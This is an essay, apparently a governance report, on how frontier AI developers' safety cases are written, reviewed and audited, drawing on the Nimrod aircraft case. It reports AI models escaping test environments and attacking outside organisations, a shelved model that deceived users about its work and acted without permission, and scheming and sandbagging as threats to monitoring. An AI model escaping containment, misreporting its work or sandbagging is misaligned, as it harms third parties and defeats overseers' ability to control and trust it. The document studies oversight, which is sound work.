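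The same post sets out a procedure for these cases. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary of the post for a Chinese financial news site, describes these steps:

1. The case covers the training itself, the sandbox that contains the model, and the monitoring of what it does.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
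3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance review.
5. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

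If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause the affected runs takes effect immediately. OpenAI would publish its findings after a serious incident, but the list of things to publish doesn't include the safety case.

This procedure is better than the one the Ministry of Defence followed for the Nimrod in 2004, which did not require anyone to write a dissent. A dissenter who had read BAE Systems' reports would almost certainly have noticed the open hazards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November 2026 the company had begun to use safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. But the company said only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee.

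OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of the company's own leaders. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy for powerful models, the group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI set up that committee, it said company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. A committee that relies on such briefings is in much the same position as the Nimrod project team, which attended a presentation but didn't read the reports.

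### The Nimrod's roles and the developer's

| Role | Nimrod | An AI developer's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Hawker Siddeley and British Aerospace, forerunners of BAE Systems | The developer |
| Author of the case | BAE Systems, then the ministry's project team | The developer's staff |
| Buyer | The ministry | The developer, when it decides to use or release the model; outside customers buy access later |
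| Operator | The RAF | The developer, which trains the model and usually runs it on computers it controls; customers give it tasks |
| Reviewer | QinetiQ | Colleagues and senior leaders, with some outside assessors |
| People at risk | The crew, and anyone under the flight path | Users, and people who have never dealt with the developer |

The concern in the last row became real in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test. The Nimrod's crew, by contrast, belonged to the organisation that accepted the safety case, and the RAF could have grounded the aircraft.

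An AI developer also has a different financial stake from BAE Systems, which sold the ministry a safety case. Nobody pays the developer for writing one, so it has no reason to pad the document to justify an invoice, or to leave hazards open to save money on a fixed-price contract. Its income comes from releasing the model. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, and ten people spend three months on the safety case at a cost of $1 million. A finding that delays the release by six weeks would cost the developer $420 million. Changing how the company pays the people who write the case would do little to reduce a conflict of interest that large.

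A customer's refusal to buy the model isn't a rejection of the safety case, because the developer can still use the model internally and sell it to everyone else. A bank's refusal also doesn't protect an outside company that the model might attack during training. Regulators could reject the case on behalf of such outsiders, but none of the three procedures requires a regulator to accept the case before release.

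### Setting the test and marking it

A developer can influence the result before it runs any tests, because it chooses which dangers count. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the risk of large-scale persuasion by AI from the framework. The company now handles that risk through rules on how its models behave and restrictions on political campaigning. OpenAI wanted the framework to focus on dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion arguably does not meet the last criterion, since it tends to work slowly. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue rather than a core risk.

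Anthropic has also changed its own rules. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be true, but a company that didn't want to pause would make the same argument.

An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework when the rules become expensive, which a nuclear licensee can't do with the conditions of its licence. But a framework that nobody could change would soon be out of date, and a revision can also make the rules stricter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test.

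Developers also interpret their own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that this required safeguards against the model working against its developer. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards to apply only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, which it didn't believe this one could. OpenAI may well have meant that, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it, and chose the tests that put the model outside it.

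In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing the model's safety information. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international pledge to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

How a limit on AI is measured matters as much as where it is set. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a limit. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other evaluations.

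OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching a limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI has published its own models' scores over time, but outsiders can't check them because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

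The evidence can also come from the developer's own models. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its containment, and its guidelines recommend using AI agents to find and repair faulty training tasks. Its monitoring system passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). People couldn't read that much activity, and the models can be good at this work. In one exercise, the models found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

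A flaw that a model finds is good evidence, because an engineer can confirm it. A model's failure to find any flaws is harder to interpret. It may have missed the same things as the model it was checking, particularly if the two had similar training, and a deceptive model could hide what it found. OpenAI seems aware of part of this problem. Its guidelines call for a way to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as grading other models or producing their training data, so that staff can remove its influence, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

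Safety engineers have a broader complaint about such tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases for AI mostly try to justify release once development is over. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one step in the argument. AI safety cases tend to rest on the developer finding nothing wrong at the end. That gives a lot of weight to tests chosen by a developer who hopes to find nothing and can select favourable results, as the consultant did with the fuel pipe.

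OpenAI's proposal answers some of this, because its cases begin during training. But it leaves out the earlier stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and the later use of the model. Feakins and colleagues think that splitting the argument by stage obscures how the stages affect each other. OpenAI wrote a separate document in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. Its risk assessments apply to models the company has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

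Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for a conclusion may well stop looking once it has enough support. OpenAI's compulsory dissent is a sensible response, as long as the dissenter has time to do the work and won't be penalized for doing it well.

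### Whether employees can say no

If each of OpenAI's three senior reviewers would stop a dangerous run half the time, and they judged independently, all three would let it through one time in eight. If they all read the same summary and trusted it, the chance would be nearer one in two. Their interests also overlap, because all three work for the company that wants the model, and the head of research may be judging a run that their own department planned. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter article that mostly welcomes the guidelines, thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

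Some OpenAI employees warned the company about its security before the Hugging Face attack. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security followed. The employees are anonymous, but the New York Times saw the messages. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and recognises that it needs to move faster on security.

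This is the most direct evidence that a release date affected a developer's safety decisions. It doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, and the executives may have thought the risk was small. If so, they were like the people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case and assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had raised concerns inside the company about possible new designs that would make models harder to understand or control.

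Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation. A company has legitimate secrets, and some of these researchers had set their messages to disappear. But remaining employees, including whoever has to write the next dissent, can't see the investigation either, so they may become more cautious even if the company acted properly. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting its board's committee review any dismissal of someone who has recently objected to a safety case.

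### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the same week that OpenAI published its guidelines, it announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

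The decision shows that a developer's own tests can produce an unwelcome result and that its leaders can act on it. Outsiders had no access to the model and probably wouldn't have known about the results. By contrast, none of the three organisations involved in the Nimrod's safety case stopped the process when they could have. But OpenAI had only just published its guidelines, so the decision should be credited more to the tests than to the new procedure.

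OpenAI's decision not to release the model is much weaker evidence about what the company would do if safety and profit conflicted, because a model that misleads its users about its work is also a bad product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and could reuse the base model.

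An outsider should infer little about OpenAI from its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose one kind of developer stops nearly any unsafe model, and another stops only those that would also be bad for business. The first kind would have shelved Astra 90% of the time and the second 80%. Someone who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either kind should now be 53% confident that it is the first. If the model had been excellent for customers and dangerous only to third parties, the second kind might have shelved it 10% of the time, and the same decision would have justified 90% confidence.

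OpenAI's pauses in training are better evidence, because they were expensive and brought customers little direct benefit. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It said its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. It paused its most capable models again in September, when a configuration error gave one of them limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

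Both pauses followed incidents, and a company under that much scrutiny may have expected to lose more by continuing than by pausing. Anthropic delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of the developer's motives than either pause, but Anthropic is the only source for the reason.

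Developers have also reported information that reflects badly on them. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computer systems, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such disclosures are partly prudent, because a victim may find out anyway. OpenAI's disclosure of the results for GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive, since it could have quietly skipped the release.

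Outsiders hear about the models that developers shelve and the incidents they disclose, but these examples don't show how often doubtful results end with a release. A developer could help by publishing every release decision in a year, with the original test plan, each threshold that changed and each dissent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases.

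### Safety cases for a model that becomes part of something else

Many firms build products on a developer's model, and each has to decide whether its own product is safe. In other industries, component suppliers help by documenting the conditions under which their claims hold. A maker of electronic safety equipment under IEC 61508 supplies a safety manual, and the car and railway standards have similar documents. AI developers don't currently provide these, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they should.

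In a 12-week trial, researchers studied an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The researchers examined the danger of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims, for example by hiding harmful code in a product. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case on scheming, so they tried to use it as RobotCorp's starting point.

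It didn't transfer, for three reasons:

- The case covered use inside Google, and assumed Google's own oversight of the model. A customer gets the model without the oversight.
- It ruled out only "severe" harm, which its reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from bad code below $10 million, a limit 100 times stricter.
- Its authors and reviewers had both identified objections that remained unresolved.

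The trial team had to design its own controls for RobotCorp, such as monitoring the agent's code and making the robots more resilient to bad software. It had no evidence yet that these would work, so it changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to invest in developing them. The exercise used a fictional company and tested only one developer's case, but the first two problems would affect almost any customer who tried to reuse a case written for the developer's own offices.

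Barrett and colleagues want a developer's component safety case to state the conditions of use and what the customer has to do to meet them. The developer would also describe how the model can fail or be attacked, and how reliable it is, so that customers don't have to work this out themselves. Finally, it would publish test results on the harmful abilities of one exact version of the model, in a form customers can use to design their controls. RobotCorp's draft case lasted three months, and a move to a newer version of Gemini would have required new checks before the agent could change any code.

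The conditions would have to be specific enough for a customer to tell when it can't meet them. Suppose the developer's claim holds only if a person reviews every code change, and each review takes ten minutes. A small robot company whose agent makes 500 changes a day would need more than 83 hours of review daily, or 11 full-time reviewers. It should then slow the agent down, find another control or buy something else. A vague condition such as "appropriate human oversight" would hide the problem, just as "user training" does when a maker of hospital software lists it as a control.

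It isn't clear what the main claim of a developer's safety case for its own model could be. The simplest claim is that the model is incapable of causing the harm in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues expect this to stop being credible for the most capable models. A developer could instead argue that the model would never try to cause the harm, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that establishes this. For now, customers have to rely mostly on their own controls.

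A developer would still be writing about its own product, and could use the conditions of use to shift blame to its customers. But a robot company that would have to pay for an injury has a reason to read the safety case closely, and a large customer could make the safety case a condition of the contract and send it back if it wasn't satisfied.

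## Outside checks on AI developers' safety cases

A customer can send back a developer's safety case only if it has someone who can tell what is wrong with the case, and few robot companies do. Outside reviewers have examined a handful of developers' cases, including the Google DeepMind case that RobotCorp's researchers couldn't reuse.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if its aims differed from its developer's. The argument has two steps:

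1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is working in.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first step matters a lot because if a model could cause severe harm without stealth, its poor results in stealth tests would give little reassurance.

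*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in all. The team knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some members had not worked on safety cases before. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

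Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the first person to speak wouldn't shape everyone else's opinion. The team then listed ways the model could cause harm and developed four of them in detail. Two members went through every step of the argument, taking one branch each, and then criticised each other's work. The team also looked for real events that contradicted the premises. Finally, it wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails. The reviewers tried to show that the model was not safe to use, to offset the authors' natural wish to show that it was.

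They found problems with the scope. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Gmail. It is unclear whether "the model" includes the tools and long-term memory that people may attach to it. The main claim, as worded in the argument diagram, covers any severe harm, but most of the text is about harm through scheming.

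The case also never defines "severe harm". Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers couldn't judge a claim with no threshold, so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The first step of the argument relies on the premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Google DeepMind described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.

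They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, only access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed.

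The second example falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both examples were accidents, so Google DeepMind could reply that its premise was about sabotage. But a saboteur could send out a similar update and call it a mistake, and the main claim covers any severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore a good reason to doubt the premise, at least until Google DeepMind explains which controls would have stopped it.

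The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also objected that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. Proof is a demanding standard, because nobody has a reliable way to meet it, but a safety case about scheming has to address the possibility.

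### What the review could not settle

The reviewers found that the published argument didn't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, though they didn't find that the model was dangerous. They praised the argument for being clearer than most about its structure and weaknesses. Some of the documents they found missing, such as a full hazard analysis, may exist inside Google.

Google DeepMind may also never have used the safety case to decide whether to release a model. It cited the case in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a later version of its safety framework called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had supported a decision or was research, and they judged it by the standard for a decision. Some of their criticisms are too harsh if it was research, but outsiders should be able to find out if it supported a decision.

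The reviewers had a small interest of their own. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop, so they had some reason to find it useful. But they openly reported that one part of it, a formal weighing of the evidence, produced results that were "not directly useful".

Speed is a bigger difficulty. Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months, and one round of review took three months. But the six reviewers' pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the main doubts, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of them. With closer contact, the team could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. A regulator could do the same, and keep the longer review for cases that pass the first reading.

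### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has seen much more of the evidence behind Anthropic's risk reports. Its first review covered a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage people's work. METR (2025) says that it read redacted and unredacted drafts, and that Anthropic gave it a critique by the company's internal stress-testing team, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. The report and the review each went through several revisions, and METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

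METR (2026) then reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again without redactions. It thought Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence clearly, but doubted that the tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough, because a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR had the same main disagreement with both versions of the report it reviewed, one from 11 February and one it received on 3 March.

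The most revealing review concerns Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy for it, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

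METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in this survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. The survey's introduction stated that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

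Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. It did not follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied less risk, so it could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. The consultant on the survey aircraft similarly re-examined the fuel leaks only when the first answer was unwelcome. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

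The fifth employee never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) called this a miscount in its original review, then wrote a second review assuming Anthropic would correct it. METR promised a further review if the corrected report differed in a way that affected its opinions. The expected correction changed the description of one answer and left Anthropic's conclusion the same.

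METR agreed with that conclusion, but based on its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research, rather than on Anthropic's evidence. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model in February, a month before this review began. A review at that point might well have reached a different conclusion.

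METR's general policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models and computing credits. It still depends on developers, because it can't review unpublished evidence unless they share it. For the review of automated research, Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove only sensitive information.

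METR has already tried such terms on a larger scale, in a voluntary pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models work through a problem. Each company got a private report and could decide which of its secrets METR might publish, but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Outside review still depends heavily on someone asking for it. When Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest, had the authority to request a review but had not done so, as Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

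### Six ways to arrange a check

| Checker | Who selects it | Who pays | What it sees | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | What the contract allows | The developer |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | Depends on the agreement | Potentially internal models, records and staff | The developer, unless the agreement gives the evaluator a veto |
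| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to share, unless a law compels it | The developer, unless a law gives the government that power |
| Licensed private verifier | Usually the developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer | What the licensing rules require | A regulator, if the law makes approval compulsory |
| Statutory auditor | Usually the developer | The developer | Records that the law opens to auditors | A regulator that acts on the audit |
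| Insurer | Itself, since it decides whom to cover | The developer, through the premium | What it demands before offering cover | The insurer, if the law makes cover compulsory |

Embedded evaluators are the newest outside check. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and two months later OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors.

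An evaluator inside the company can see a test fail before anyone has decided how to describe it in a report. This could fix the main weakness of the METR reviews, which began from documents the developer had already written. But people who work beside a team for a year tend to adopt its views. Boeing's in-house certifiers also had excellent access, and many of them felt pressure from their employer. An embedded evaluator should therefore be paid by someone other than the company, and be able to send an objection to the board or a regulator without the team's permission.

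Government institutes also have a conflict of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't need developers' fees, but it tests unreleased models by agreement with the developers, and a harsh report might make the next agreement harder to get.

### Safeguards for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a proper audit of a leading AI developer would involve. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, and choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company preferred. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A finding would lapse when its assumptions no longer held, for example because the developer had updated the model.

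To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose all financial relationships with developers. They also want standard terms that stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor. They propose a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the American board that oversees the accountants who audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues don't rule out developers paying their auditors, but they call for urgent work on alternatives.

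They also grade audits by how much an outsider can rely on them. At the first of four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more non-public information and need to trust the company less, and they recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth.

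Some of the people behind the proposal would benefit from it. Its many co-authors include staff of METR and of the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI. According to Fortune (2026), that company also helps fund Brundage's institute, AVERI, as do some employees of AI developers in a personal capacity. These interests don't make the recommendations wrong, and several of them would make auditors' work harder, but the recommendations deserve the same scrutiny that the paper recommends for auditors.

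### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

American legislators have been more interested in licensed private firms, which they call independent verification organisations. The government decides what counts as safe enough and licenses the firms, and the firms check the developers. Supporters think private specialists understand the technology better than an agency could and can update their standards faster. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such a firm and have it report to federal officials.

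The Institute for Law and AI argues in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that when developers select and pay their verifiers, the verifiers gain financially from being lenient.

Defenders of the bill compare it with rules in other industries. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft can fly, and that public companies don't approve their own accounts. These examples support having a check, but they don't answer the objection, because Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's work on the 737 MAX, and public companies hire and pay their auditors.

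A verifier needs its licence more than it needs any one client, so the threat of losing the licence can deter it from approving a bad safety case. This works only if the regulator rechecks a good deal of the verifier's work, as some invented figures show. Suppose a verifier earns $4 million a year from each of two developers. If it refuses to approve one developer's safety case, there is a 50% chance that the developer will take its business elsewhere for five years, so refusing costs the verifier $10 million on average. If it approves a bad safety case and the regulator finds out, it loses its licence and all $40 million of its income over those five years. Approving the bad case is therefore more profitable unless the regulator has more than a 25% chance of finding out.

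Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model laws for verifiers, also concedes part of the objection. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms, and that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. It leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many. A single verifier would leave developers no more lenient one to switch to, but it would have less reason to work quickly or improve.

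Another option is to keep several verifiers but stop developers from choosing among them. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the verifiers. A similar system made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Developers would still control access to their models, so the plan needs a law or contract that gives the verifiers access.

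### Insurers as checkers

The Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Of the six kinds of checker, only an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to read the safety case sceptically. It can charge more or refuse cover if the case doesn't satisfy it.

Insurers may not yet be able to check developers' safety cases. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. Some insurers are ceasing to cover AI altogether. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that standard forms for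 excluding AI from liability policies came into use in January 2026. However, much of this concerns businesses that use AI, and an insurer assessing only five or six developers could study each one more closely.

The cap on an insurer's payout is a harder problem to solve. If a policy covers losses up to $500 million, a $1 billion disaster costs the insurer as much as a $50 billion one, so the insurer has no greater financial reason to prevent the larger one. Insurance therefore suits moderate harms better than the catastrophes that developers' safety cases mostly address. An insurer could still help by hiring an outside evaluator, who would then be working for a client that wants to know about any problems.

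### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws and agreements requires every leading developer to have its safety case reviewed by someone it neither chooses nor pays.

| Law or agreement | What it does about outside checks | Does it require a reviewer the developer neither chooses nor pays? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions | No: the developer appoints them |
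| EU AI Act | Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so | Not routinely, but the Commission can impose one |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, including how they use outside assessors | No |
| California, SB 813 | The state will designate expert verifiers | No: using one is voluntary, and the developer may pay |
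| California, AB 1405 | From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register and meet rules on independence | No: it regulates auditors, not who hires them |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires audits from 2028 | Probably not: under audit laws, the company usually hires and pays the auditor |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No |
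| White House accord | Six technology companies agreed in September 2026 to internal controls and an external auditor | No: it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court |

California has gone into the most detail about independence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) dealt with transparency, and the state added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. The Institute for Law and AI had described the first of these, SB 813, as a failed bill that would have protected approved developers from lawsuits. The version the governor signed has no such protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit, but the audit isn't conclusive.

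The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires verifiers to manage their conflicts of interest and stay free of the developer's control. A developer may pay them at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for approval, but whether the developer hires the verifier again next year can still depend on the result, as long as no one puts that in writing. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the state has until January 2028 to decide how verifiers will qualify.

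The other law, AB 1405, became weaker on its way through the legislature. An earlier draft, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept such a job only during the audit. It also bars anyone from auditing if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This may cover a recent employee, but people would have to argue that case by case. Brundage and colleagues had recommended waiting periods in both directions eight months earlier.

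The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a reviewer whom the developer neither chooses nor pays. If a developer answers the Commission's questions inadequately, or the Commission suspects a serious EU-wide risk, the Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to examine it. It can then order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission needs enough expertise of its own to recognise an inadequate answer. The power is most useful once a model is on sale, and the Act may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.
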